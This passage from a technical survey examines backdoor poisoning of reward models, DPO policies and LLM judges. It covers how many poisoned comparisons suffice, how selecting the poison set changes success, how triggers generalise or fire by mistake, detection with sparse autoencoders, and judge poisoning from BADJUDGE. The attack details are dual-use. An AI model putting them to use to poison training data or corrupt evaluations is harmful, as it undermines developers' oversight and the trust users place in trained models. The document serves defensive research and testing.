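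The larger model was not consistently safer. The attack was slightly less effective on the 13B model than on the smaller one when 0.5% of comparisons were poisoned, but much more effective at 3%. Baumgärtner and colleagues, who planted favorable or unfavorable mentions of companies and groups, also trained a smaller version of their reward model. On Anthropic's data, the smaller version chose the attacker's response in 74% of pairs and the larger version in 88%. On the data from Reddit votes, both chose it in 90%.

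### Other pairs and other triggers

Most of these experiments poisoned randomly chosen pairs. Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning the pairs whose two responses differed most in harmfulness, according to an unpoisoned reward model, and poisoning only pairs with prompts about a single subject, such as murder. The table gives the 7B model's triggered accuracy for each method.

| Poisoning rate | Random pairs | Most harmful pairs | Single topic |
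|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% | not tested |

Rando and Tramèr describe the three ways of selecting pairs as comparable, which is fair at 4% and above. At lower rates, the gaps between them are too wide to be explained by which test pairs were sampled, since that standard error is about one percentage point. Random pairs did the most damage at 0.5% and the least at 3%. Rando and Tramèr published only one accuracy for each setting, so we can't tell whether the selection method caused these differences or whether the order would change in another training run.

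Poisoning comparisons on only one topic, at a rate of 3%, lowered accuracy to 30% on test prompts that covered many kinds of harm. The reward model had extended the reversal to topics that no poisoned pair covered, so a tester does not need to guess the attacker's topic to find this kind of backdoor.

The result does not depend on the word SUDO either. Rando and Tramèr repeated the 7B experiments with six other triggers: a single dollar sign, a row of question marks, two strings unlike ordinary text, a run-together phrase describing the intended behavior, and a long invented word. Clean and triggered accuracy followed similar trends for all seven triggers. The dollar sign is a single token, the smallest unit of text the model reads, so a string's length does not indicate whether it could be a trigger.

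### Does the count matter, or the share?

If an attack needs to poison 0.5% of the comparisons, a developer who collects ten times as much data forces the attacker to poison ten times as many. If it needs about 200 poisoned comparisons whatever the size of the dataset, collecting more data gives no protection. Rando and Tramèr's experiments don't show which is true, because they kept the size of the dataset fixed, so the number and share of poisoned comparisons rose together.

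The strongest evidence for a fixed count comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. They counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger made the trained model write gibberish.

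The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest one's. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this had almost no effect on the result. Souly and colleagues ran each configuration three times with different random seeds, training 72 models in total.

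The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success rate, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. However, the added clean data consisted of harmless instructions. The clean examples most relevant to the backdoor, harmful requests that the model should refuse, always equaled the poisoned examples in number.

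No published experiment appears to have run the same test on a reward model, adding clean comparisons while holding the number of poisoned pairs fixed. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on poisoning after pretraining, including Rando and Tramèr's, did not examine how the mix of clean and poisoned data affects an attack's success. Reward models learn from rankings rather than by imitating text, so the finding may or may not carry over to them.

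An attacker should need a fixed number of poisoned comparisons for some triggers and a fixed share of the dataset for others. Suppose m honest comparisons contain the trigger, and the attacker adds n more of the same kind with every label reversed. A reward model that fits the labels exactly will reverse its preference on those prompts once n exceeds m. If the trigger is an invented string, m is zero, and extra honest data never contradicts the attack. If the trigger is a topic that appears in 1% of 42,500 comparisons, m is 425, and the attacker would need ten times as many poisoned pairs in a dataset ten times as large. Collecting more honest data should therefore help mainly against triggers that occur naturally. Real training fits the labels less exactly, and all comparisons adjust the same weights, so more honest data could still weaken a rare trigger indirectly.

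The closest evidence from reward models comes from Baumgärtner and colleagues, who poisoned a dataset of 44,000 pairs from Anthropic and one of 349,000 pairs from Reddit, varying how many pairs they added. In the table, "tone pairs" are the added comparisons that taught the reward model to penalize mentions in the opposite tone. Training made one pass over each dataset.

| Dataset and added pairs | Share | Chose the attacker's mention over the original response | Chose the original response over a mention in the opposite tone |
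|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, none | 0% | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| Anthropic, 2,000 with tone pairs | 4.6% | 87.8% | 78.7% |
| Anthropic, 1,000 with tone pairs | 2.3% | 86.2% | 20.6% |
| Anthropic, 1,000 without tone pairs | 2.3% | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| Reddit, none | 0% | 64.7% | 35.3% |
| Reddit, 3,500 with tone pairs | 1.0% | 89.8% | 70.9% |
| Reddit, 2,000 with tone pairs | 0.6% | 78.7% | 61.0% |
| Reddit, 2,000 without tone pairs | 0.6% | 98.1% | 2.0% |

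The two runs with 2,000 pairs and tone pairs used the same mix of pair types, so they come closest to holding the count fixed. Poisoning raised the preference for the attacker's mention by 66 percentage points on Anthropic's data, but by only 14 on the Reddit data, which had eight times as many clean pairs. This could mean that the extra clean pairs diluted the attack. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because the Reddit responses are longer and different in kind, and the unpoisoned reward model already preferred the rewritten response in most pairs, which left less room for a rise.

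The number of poisoned pairs required depends on what the attacker wants. On Anthropic's data, 1,000 pairs made the reward model prefer mentions of the target almost as strongly as 2,000 pairs did, but were too few to make it sensitive to tone. With 1,000 pairs, it usually favored a mention even when the tone was the opposite of the intended one. The outcome also varied with the target. With 2,000 pairs, the reward model chose favorable mentions of Coca-Cola over the original response 97% of the time, but unfavorable ones only 71% of the time.

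A backdoor that triggers complicated behavior can take far more poisoned data than one that triggers a simple reaction such as gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes attempts to plant backdoors in models that act as agents. One model with 4 billion parameters was trained on 100 billion tokens at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded in 22.5% of cases, even though a case counted as a success if just one of 32 attempts worked. If the poisoning rate refers to tokens, that is about 100 million poisoned tokens, some 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At lower poisoning rates, the attack almost never succeeded. These were single runs, but they are a reason not to apply the figure of 250 to every kind of backdoor.

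*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports a similar contrast between attack scenarios. In one task, 100 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data, gave a success rate of at least 99% in two scenarios. In three variants of another scenario, the rate stayed below 8% even with twice the poisoning.

### The same number of examples, from 3% to 80%

An attack's success also depends on which poisoned examples the attacker uses. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Pick Your Poison*, using supervised fine-tuning of LLaMA-3-8B. They fixed the model, the clean data, the trigger, the target behavior and the number of poisoned examples, and varied only which poisoned examples they drew from a common pool. The attack's success rate on new inputs ranged from 3% to 80%.

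One backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests that contained a particular date phrase. With four poisoned examples among 200 clean ones, randomly chosen sets averaged a 4% success rate. The best of 1,500 random sets reached 39%, and a set found by a trained search method reached 72%. In larger runs with nine poisoned examples among 900 clean ones, random sets averaged 20% and the search reached 80%.

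The success rate did not rise steadily with the number of examples either. In a set that Muhamed and colleagues built up one example at a time, two examples gave 0%, three gave 33% and four gave 76%. Four copies of the most effective example gave 0%. The examples worked in combination, so finding that two had no effect would not have shown that four were safe.

These experiments used tiny training sets and did not involve reward models, but they still weaken any claim to have found a minimum. A threshold measured with random examples describes a typical attack, and a careful attacker might need fewer. Rando and Tramèr tested one selection rule, picking the most harmful pairs first, and at 0.5% it worked worse than random selection. Some sets of 212 pairs could still be more effective than others, because ranking pairs one by one can miss combinations that work well together.

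The search at the smaller scale required 1,500 rounds of training and testing, and knowledge of the clean data. An annotator who sees one prompt at a time couldn't run that search, so random selection is a reasonable model of that attack. Someone who publishes a finished dataset could run it first, so the figures from random selection may understate the risk from downloaded data.

Theoretical work supports the same conclusion for attackers who can only change labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a method that takes a poisoned dataset and finds another that produces the same reward function with fewer changed labels. The number of labels changed in a successful attack is therefore an upper limit on the number it needed. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues,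 who found that an attacker who adds new comparisons, rather than changing existing labels, may need a large poisoned set to mislead this kind of training.

### Reversed labels without a trigger

The lowest share of poisoned comparisons reported for a reward model comes from the triggerless attack in which Wu and colleagues reversed labels to promote or demote a chosen response. They measured success as the percentage of other responses that the promoted one matched or outscored. To make the task hard, they promoted the response that an unpoisoned reward model scored lowest.

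The best attack on a reward model built on LLaMA-7B succeeded completely after reversing 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, in a public safety dataset of about 30,000 comparisons. The model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly changed. Wu and colleagues trained only once in this setting because of the cost. They attribute the low figure to the dataset, which covers a limited set of prompts and contains many identical or nearly identical responses, so a few reversed labels can change most of what the reward model learns about the target.

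The same methods were much less effective on simulated robots, where each comparison ranks two sequences of movements. For a one-legged hopping robot, the success rate passed 60% when the attacker reversed 5% of the labels and reached about 90% at 10%. For a robot arm and a two-legged walker, it was just over 50% even when the attacker reversed 10%. Wu and colleagues averaged these figures over five runs. The share an attacker needs can thus differ more than thirtyfold between datasets.

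The 90 labels were a small part of the dataset but may have been a large part of the comparisons that bore on the promoted response. The number of poisoned comparisons needed for a naturally occurring trigger likewise depends on how many honest comparisons concern the behavior under attack. An assessor can estimate how many there are by searching the data for the suspected topic or product. If only 50 comparisons in a large dataset mention a company, the rest of the dataset does little to protect rankings that involve that company.

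### How to report a threshold

A threshold such as "0.5% is enough" is hard to apply elsewhere because the percentage depends on what the author counts as the dataset. The 212 pairs are 0.5% of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, but they would be about 0.25% if a developer trained one reward model on both those and the basic helpfulness comparisons. Reporting the number of poisoned pairs and the size of the dataset avoids this problem. If the trigger occurs naturally, the report should also give the number of honest comparisons that contain it.

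The number of training passes matters because a second pass doubles the model's exposure to each poisoned pair without changing the number or share of poisoned pairs in the data. The order of the data may matter too. In some experiments by Souly and colleagues, attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training batch. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that crowding examples into one batch leaves fewer such updates. Rando and Tramèr's reward models had also trained on the poisoned responses during fine-tuning, before they learned to give scores. Rando and Tramèr state that the attack works without this earlier exposure, but their table does not show how many poisoned pairs it would then need.

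Repeated runs show how much a threshold depends on luck. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data, their selected examples had a 0% success rate when each update used the entire training set. Individual runs reached up to 71% with the more usual method of updating on small random batches. A single failed run at some poisoning rate is therefore weak evidence that the rate is safe. Researchers should repeat runs with different poisoned examples as well as different random seeds, and report the worst result alongside the average.

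Anyone reporting a threshold must also name the effect it refers to, because the same attack can have several thresholds. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons made the reward model wrong on most triggered pairs. It took about 5% to reverse nearly all of its rankings on those pairs, and also about 5% before the policy trained on its scores reliably showed the backdoor. A complete statement of the 0.5% threshold would be that poisoning 212 randomly chosen pairs out of about 42,500 lowered the 7B model's accuracy on triggered pairs from 73.3% to 42.5% in one published run, with clean accuracy at 74.5%.

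Finally, an experiment can set a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples needed only if it includes a number that fails. Souly and colleagues can place their threshold between 100 and 250 documents because they tested both amounts. A similar experiment for poisoned comparisons with a trigger in the prompt would train several reward models on 25, 50 and 100 poisoned pairs, then repeat the series with ten times as many clean comparisons.

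## What the learned trigger responds to, and when it fires by mistake

The attacker chooses the trigger, but the reward model may learn any feature that separates the poisoned comparisons from the honest ones. If every poisoned prompt ends in the same capitalized word, the model could learn to respond to that word, to any capitalized word at the end of a prompt, or to any string that looks out of place there. The training data rules out one of these features only if it contains honest comparisons with that feature.

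A reward model may also learn the words of a trigger phrase separately, so that part of the phrase adds part of the bonus. Suppose a three-word phrase adds 4 points to a response's score, and the model treats each word as a separate feature. Because the words always appear together, training raises their weights equally, to 1.33 points each. A response that is 2 points worse than its rival then wins by 2 with the full phrase and by 0.67 with two of the words, but loses by 0.67 with only one. Real models can also learn the combination as a single feature, in which case one word alone adds nothing.

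A tester therefore needs to know whether a backdoor works on prompts and topics the attacker never poisoned, whether near-variants of the trigger activate it, and whether unrelated inputs activate it by mistake (false activation). Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Rando and Tramèr's reward models reversed their rankings on topics that no poisoned comparison covered, but that doesn't show whether a misspelled SUDO would have worked. Their tests of seven trigger strings don't show this either, because they trained a separate model for each string and tested it with that same string. Most of the evidence on variants and false activation comes from policies and classifiers.

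### Variants of a fixed phrase

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted backdoors in a small classifier that flags prompt injection, which is text written to hijack an AI application. The classifier was built on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The poisoned examples were attacks labeled as harmless, and each began by citing a section of one RFC, a type of numbered document used for internet standards. Lelle then tested 42 openings. Citing any RFC got 96% of attacks past the classifier, but citing other standards in the same format worked only 17% of the time. The classifier had apparently learned the rare token "RFC" rather than the general form of a citation.

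The same phrase produced a different learned trigger in a classifier built on Llama 3.2 1B, which passed 90% of attacks that opened with lower-case "per", the phrase's first word, and 5% of those with other openings. Lelle also planted a longer phrase, made mostly of common English words, in the Qwen model. That backdoor depended on capitalization but still worked after changes to the verb and the ending. A tester who knew only the attacker's exact string could not have predicted which variants worked.

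Other experiments also disagree about how closely the input must match the trigger. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), a three-word trigger succeeded in 99% of cases on a sentiment dataset, while one of its words alone succeeded in 21%. Microsoft, however, found that partial and corrupted triggers still activated backdoors in language models at high rates. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference and that substitute words also worked, and it concludes that the exact wording hardly matters. Lelle's case-sensitive backdoor is a counterexample, so a tester has to measure how much variation in the trigger each model tolerates.

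### Years and versions absent from the poisoned data

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a backdoor trained on part of an ordered series extends to the rest of it. They trained policies with DPO, so there was no separate reward model to measure. Every training prompt ended by stating the current year. In 97% of the comparisons, the year was 2022 or 2023 and the labels were clean. In the other 3%, the year was 2024 or 2025 and the labels were poisoned. They then tested the policies on years from 2020 to 2027, and repeated the experiment with version numbers. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, graded the responses but was not used in training.

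The table gives the helpfulness scores. Each cell holds the scores for two consecutive years or versions.

| Policy and tag | Earlier, unseen | Honest in training | Poisoned in training | Later, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, year | 63.0, 63.0 | 63.0, 63.2 | 27.5, 27.2 | 28.2, 32.1 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, year | 62.7, 62.7 | 62.9, 63.1 | 18.8, 17.9 | 18.7, 18.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, version | 63.2, 63.2 | 63.1, 63.1 | 50.1, 53.9 | 55.9, 56.3 |
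| Qwen-1.5-14B, version | 62.1, 62.6 | 62.5, 62.5 | 36.7, 36.8 | 36.9, 37.1 |

The results for years show that both policies learned something like a boundary between 2023 and 2024. If they had memorized 2024 and 2025, they would have behaved normally for 2026 and 2027, and they would have failed for 2020 and 2021 if they had reacted to any year except 2022 and 2023. The version numbers are weaker evidence of a boundary, because every honest one began with 0 and every poisoned one with 1, so the policies could have relied on that digit alone. Llama's response to the version tag also faded with distance, and by version 1.4 only about half of the original drop remained. Since every training prompt carried a tag, these scores don't show how the policies behave on a prompt without one.

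Fu and colleagues also compared eight fixed triggers for a backdoor that makes the policy mention Tesla, again with 3% of the data poisoned. The trigger SUDO raised the share of responses that mentioned Tesla by 97 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 99 in Qwen-1.5-14B. The word "please" raised it by only 7 and 3 points, probably because unpoisoned prompts often contain it. A tester with limited time is therefore better off trying strings that look out of place before common words.

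### Anger as a trigger

In *GREAT*, the trigger is an angry tone. The attacker wants the policy to comply with violent requests when the user sounds angry and to refuse them otherwise. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,700 angry remarks for the attacker to choose from and another 560 for testing. *GREAT* attached remarks from the first set to violent prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness data, reversed the preferences, and trained policies with DPO. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses when 10% of the data was poisoned.

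| Trigger in the poisoned data | Violent request with a trigger from training | Violent request with an unseen angry remark | Normal input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word SUDO | 87.4% | 51.2% | 28.0% |
| One random angry remark | 79.8% | 53.3% | 27.8% |
| 2,000 random angry remarks | 82.6% | 63.4% | 28.1% |
| 2,000 remarks chosen to represent the whole set | 86.1% | 85.6% | 28.1% |

The policy trained on SUDO was not trained to associate anger with compliance, but it still gave harmful responses to 51% of violent requests that came with an angry remark. Compared with this rough baseline, the most varied poisoning added about 34 percentage points. Training on a single angry remark added only 2, so that policy had probably learned the remark's wording. The policies learned to respond to anger itself only when the poisoned examples had little else in common. When the angry remarks were about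 topics absent from the dataset, the policy in the last row gave harmful responses 87% of the time, compared with 49% for the SUDO policy.

About 28% of responses to normal inputs were harmful, regardless of the trigger. The comparison includes no unpoisoned policy, so it is unclear how much of this came from the trigger firing by mistake and how much from ordinary failure. With 1% of the data poisoned, the same model's rate was about 24%, which suggests that heavier poisoning caused some of the harm.

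*GREAT* also trained policies with PPO, which does use a reward model. At 10% poisoning, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful responses to 75% of violent requests with unseen angry remarks, about the same as with remarks from training. But the experiment tested only the policy. The policy had also been trained on the poisoned examples during earlier supervised fine-tuning, so the result does not prove that the reward model had learned to respond to anger.

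### Triggers that leak

Some triggers hardly restrict when the backdoor fires. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* compares nine trigger phrases for a backdoor that makes Qwen3-8B forward the user's question to an attacker's server. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model, to plant the backdoor with each phrase in a separate copy of the model. They then measured how often each copy contacted the server with and without its phrase, before any reinforcement learning, which can strengthen such behavior even when the rewards are honest.

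Phrases that resembled formatting instructions, such as the opening of a list of answer choices, worked best as triggers. The model contacted the server on 94–95% of inputs that contained the trigger and 0–18% of inputs that did not. When the trigger was a common medical phrase, such as a fragment of a blood-pressure reading, the model contacted the server on 28–29% of inputs that did not contain it. A model poisoned without any trigger did so on 32% of inputs, so a medical trigger did almost nothing to hide the behavior.

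The medical phrases were rare in samples of general text, so rarity does not explain the difference. The researchers suspect that the phrases' short length mattered more, but they did not establish the cause. The phrases that worked best were also instructions that appeared at predictable places in the prompt, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from those of format and position. Random sampling would soon expose a backdoor that fires on 28% of ordinary inputs, so the backdoors an assessor is likely to encounter after routine testing will mostly have triggers that rarely fire by mistake.

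### Looking inside a backdoored reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines what the trigger changes inside Rando and Tramèr's reward model with 10% poisoning. It mainly uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's internal activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input. Each number is the strength of one feature, and many features correspond to a recognizable pattern, so researchers can examine or suppress them individually.

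The researchers took activations from the model's twelfth layer, converted them into 16,384 sparse features, and averaged each feature over the words of the response. SUDO appeared only in the prompt, so any difference had to come from how it changed the model's processing of the response. They then trained a small classifier to tell pairs whose ranking SUDO had reversed from the same kind of pairs without SUDO. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the harmlessness data, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time with the sparse features and 54.3% with the raw activations. On TruthfulQA, it was right 99.3% of the time with the sparse features and 88.7% with the raw activations.

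The gap on the harmlessness data may be exaggerated. Another classifier, which used a compressed version of the raw activations, scored 34.5%, far too low to be bad luck. One possible cause is the random split between training and test data. If the training data contained a pair with SUDO and the test data contained the same pair without it, a classifier that had memorized the pair would answer wrongly. That would lower the weaker classifiers' scores and make sparse features look better by comparison.

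Suppressing features provides stronger evidence, because it tests whether they cause the reversal. The researchers suppressed the 200 features whose average activation SUDO raised most. This restored the correct ranking in 95.1% of the reversed pairs on the harmlessness data and 95.5% on TruthfulQA. Suppressing 200 random features on the harmlessness data restored only 14.1%, so the effect depends on which features are suppressed.

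A learned correction was less consistent. It left the reward model unchanged and added a weighted sum of the rescaled features to each score. This restored 21.3% of the reversed pairs on the harmlessness data and 91.5% on TruthfulQA, probably because a weighted sum cannot easily undo a reversal. A feature that only detects SUDO is about equally strong for both responses, so it contributes little to the margin between them. The correction must therefore learn which response is better. That may be easier on TruthfulQA, where the better answers came from the dataset and the worse ones from language models.

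*LLM Forensics* (2026) gives a reason to test separately which features detect a trigger and which control the model's response. It studied language models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. Some sparse features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Other features carried the signal through the model or tracked the new language. The reward-model experiment suppressed 200 features at once. Its result shows that the group contains the cause of the reversal, but not which features detect SUDO and which change the scores.

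Both the classifier and the suppression method require examples with and without the trigger, so a tester must already know the trigger or have inputs that contain it. The researchers say developers can simulate the changes they want to protect against. Developers can do this for paraphrases, but not for a secret word they don't know. The researchers tested the method on unfamiliar stock phrases and paraphrases, using a Skywork reward model instead of the poisoned one. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% for the phrases and from 94.6% to 72.5% for the paraphrases. They ran no such test for the backdoor, so it is unknown whether features found with SUDO would also reveal a lower-case or misspelled version.

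### A 0.1% false-activation rate

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports some of the few direct measurements of false activation. It planted backdoors in three language models that use software tools, then gave them 5,000 general queries without the trigger. Backdoors with a one-word trigger fired on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries, and those with triggers of four or five words fired on 0.1%. That 0.1% is about five queries, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.23%. These models were policies, not reward models, but the figures give a rough idea of how often a backdoored reward model might fire by mistake.

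If a backdoored reward model scores a million responses during training and has a false-activation rate of 0.1%, it will score about 1,000 of them as if the trigger were present when it isn't. If the true trigger appears in only 10 responses, about 99% of the backdoor's activations will be accidental. An assessor who investigates a few strange scores will therefore probably find inputs without the trigger, which may contain only a fragment of it or nothing obviously related to it.

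When a prompt-side trigger fires by mistake, it affects every response to that prompt. If GRPO samples eight responses per prompt, a million responses come from 125,000 prompts. At an error rate of 0.1%, the backdoor fires by mistake on 125 of those prompts. For each one, the reward model reverses the ranking of all eight responses, and the optimizer reinforces the worst ones. The other 99.9% of prompts still train the policy normally, so the overall effect may be too small to notice.

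Clean accuracy would not reveal the problem either. A test set of 2,200 pairs would contain about two false activations, while a reward model with 74% clean accuracy would get about 570 pairs wrong anyway. Reversals also correct some wrong rankings, so a drop of two percentage points could mean that the model reverses about 4% of ordinary rankings, 40 times the rate in this example. The nearly unchanged clean accuracy in the poisoning experiments therefore rules out frequent false activation but not a rate of 1%.

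The same arithmetic limits how useful a detector can be. Suppose the classifier with 92.7% accuracy checks a million pairs, of which 100 contain the trigger, and makes both kinds of error equally often. It will catch about 93 of the 100 and raise about 73,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 800 will be real.

Suppressing the features on every input removes the need for alarms but also causes errors. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, it reversed 4.4% of the correct rankings on harmlessness pairs without the trigger. Suppressing random features reversed 4.2%, so most of the reversals probably come from replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction.

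### A test set of variants

Asking a poisoned model for its trigger is unlikely to work. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) asked two poisoned language models to name their triggers, and their guesses scored zero for overlap with the true triggers until the researchers gave the models special training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) instead searches for triggers by getting a language model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorized. A reward model that outputs only a score can't answer questions or reproduce its training data, so a tester has to try candidate strings.

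Once a tester has a suspected trigger, a set of variants can show what the model responds to.

| Variant | What to change | What it means if the backdoor still fires |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Use lower, upper and mixed case | The model does not need the exact capitalization |
| Spelling | Drop, double or swap a letter | Typing errors could activate the backdoor |
| Position | Try the start, middle and end of the prompt, and earlier turns | Moving the trigger will not disable the backdoor |
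| Parts | Try each word alone, then pairs of words | One fragment may be doing most of the work |
| Related items | Try another year, version or standard | The model has learned a category or a boundary |
| Paraphrase | Express the same meaning or tone in other words | The model responds to meaning, and filters for exact strings will fail |
| Rare strings | Try unrelated strings of similar length | The model reacts to anything unusual, so false activation is likely |

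The tester should use the same pairs for every variant and record how the margin changes, with a comparable reward model as a control. With 400 pairs, the standard error of a reversal rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. A variant that reverses 60% of rankings in the suspect model and 5% in the control is clearly active, but a difference between 9% and 5% could be due to chance, especially when many variants are tested. At the usual 5% significance level, 50 harmless variants would produce two or three false positives, so the tester should retest any variant that appears active on new pairs.

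If a misspelled trigger reverses 30% of the rankings, it may have a weaker effect than the exact trigger on every pair, or it may work fully on some prompts and not at all on others. The tester can distinguish these cases by examining the margins. In the first case, most margins will shift partway toward their values with the exact trigger. In the second, they will form two groups, and the tester can look for what the affected prompts have in common.

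A tester needs many ordinary prompts to measure how often the backdoor activates by mistake. If none of 3,000 prompts activates it, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. Reward models also make many mistakes for other reasons, so a wrong ranking alone doesn't show that the backdoor activated. The tester should remove the suspicious word or phrase and check whether the ranking returns to normal, then repeat the test with a different word of similar length as a control.

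A negative result applies only to the kinds of string the tester tried. Lelle built a detector that perfectly separated poisoned classifiers from clean ones when some of its test strings resembled the trigger. Without such strings, it detected 83–87% of the poisoned classifiers and flagged no clean ones. One of its two measures, which looks for a string that stands out from the rest, failed completely on the case-sensitive backdoor when no test string resembled the trigger.

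Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward model is public, so a tester can try the variants on it before examining a suspect model. No published experiment appears to have done this. Existing tests of the public model used the exact word SUDO in its usual place at the end of the prompt. A tester whose strings include neither SUDO nor a variant that activates this backdoor would wrongly clear the public model, and could wrongly clear the suspect one too.

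## Backdoors in judges that write verdicts and in models that score reasoning steps

The reward models examined so far read a whole response and output one number. Many developers instead use an LLM judge, or generative reward model, which writes an assessment ending in a grade or a choice between two answers. For mathematics and other problems with long solutions, they may use a process reward model, which scores each step. An attacker can plant a trigger in a judge by poisoning the verdicts it learns from. No published study appears to have planted one in a process reward model, so the evidence there comes from unplanted weaknesses and from the rules for combining step scores into a single score.

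### Training on verdicts

A judge's input can have four parts: the instruction that the evaluated model received, the response, a rubric that states what to grade, and a reference answer that would deserve full marks. The output is usually a few sentences of feedback followed by a grade from 1 to 5 or by the letter of the better response. Developers fine-tune the judge on example verdicts with the ordinary loss for language models:

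loss = −Σ log p(next token of the verdict | input, verdict so far)

This loss doesn't compare two responses, so a bonus that depends only on the prompt doesn't cancel. A judge can learn to give a 5 to every response whose instruction contains the trigger. That would corrupt a leaderboard or a safety filter, which use the grade itself. It could also erase the difference in grade between better and worse responses. If the trigger lifts all eight responses in a GRPO group to 5, they tie and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

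The judge writes its feedback before the grade, so a trigger can act in two ways. It can make the feedback favorable, which then leads to a favorable grade, or it can leave the feedback critical and change only the grade.

A whole-number grade can also hide a trigger's partial effect. Suppose a judge assigns a weak answer probabilities of 20%, 60%, 15%, 3% and 2% for grades 1 to 5, and the trigger changes these to 10%, 45%, 8%, 2% and 35%. The average grade rises from 2.07 to 3.07, but 2 is still the most likely grade, so a judge that always outputs the most likely grade would appear unaffected.

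### Planting a trigger in a judge

The main experiments are in *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The attacker enters a language model in an evaluation and wants the judge to overrate it, so the attacker must both plant a trigger in the judge and make its own model write that trigger.

The trigger was a rare word, a particular sentence structure (syntactic trigger) or a particular writing style (stylistic trigger). The judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 100,000 examples from Feedback-Collection, a public dataset of answers with written feedback and grades. The competing model was Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on conversations that all contained the trigger. A manual check confirmed that it always wrote the trigger. This model then answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test for chat models, and the judge graded the answers.

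They poisoned 10% of the judge's training examples under three assumptions about the attacker's access:

- **Web poisoning.** The attacker posts text online that others may collect and grade, and so controls the text but not the grades. To simulate this, Tong and colleagues added the trigger only to examples that already had a grade of 5.
- **Malicious annotator.** The attacker controls text and grades but not which examples end up in the training set. Here the trigger went into a random tenth of the examples, and all of them received a 5.
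- **Full access.** The attacker also chooses the examples. Tong and colleagues picked only those with grades below 5 and raised them to 5. They call this weight poisoning, because the real-world counterpart is a poisoned judge that someone offers for download.

The table shows the average grade of answers with the trigger, the share of those answers that received a 5, and how often the poisoned judge gave clean answers the same grade as GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The unpoisoned judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 42.5% of clean answers.

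| Access | Trigger | Average grade, before and after poisoning | Share graded 5, before and after | Agreement on clean answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | Rare word | 1.31, 2.33 | 0%, 1% | 55.0% |
| Web poisoning | Style | 1.55, 1.24 | 0%, 0% | 47.5% |
| Web poisoning | Syntax | 1.39, 1.34 | 0%, 0% | 51.2% |
| Annotator | Rare word | 1.35, 2.96 | 0%, 25% | 46.2% |
| Annotator | Style | 2.38, 4.62 | 14%, 85% | 23.8% |
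| Annotator | Syntax | 1.38, 1.70 | 0%, 10% | 43.8% |
| Full | Rare word | 1.51, 4.90 | 0%, 94% | 45.0% |
| Full | Style | 1.77, 4.00 | 5%, 62% | 33.8% |
| Full | Syntax | 1.77, 4.71 | 5%, 88% | 25.0% |

Tong and colleagues summarize the web-poisoning result as a 20% inflation of the score. That figure applies only to the rare-word trigger, which raised the average grade by one point, or 20% of the maximum grade of 5 and 78% of the original average. The other two triggers lowered the grade slightly, and only one answer in 80 received a 5. Adding a trigger to correctly graded text was therefore a weak attack in this experiment, even when such text made up a tenth of the data.

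Full access raised the average score with the rare-word trigger from 1.51 to 4.90, and the averages with the other two triggers also reached at least 4. GPT-4o-mini scored the same answers at 1.6 to 1.7 on average, so the high scores don't reflect good answers.

The annotator results are harder to interpret. The rare word earned a 5 on 25% of answers in the annotator attack and 94% under full access, although every training example with the trigger had a grade of 5 in both cases. Grades in Feedback-Collection are evenly distributed, so about 8,000 of the annotator's 10,000 examples received a false grade, compared with all 10,000 under full access. That difference can't explain the gap, because 1,000 false grades were enough for a rate of 76% in another full-access experiment.

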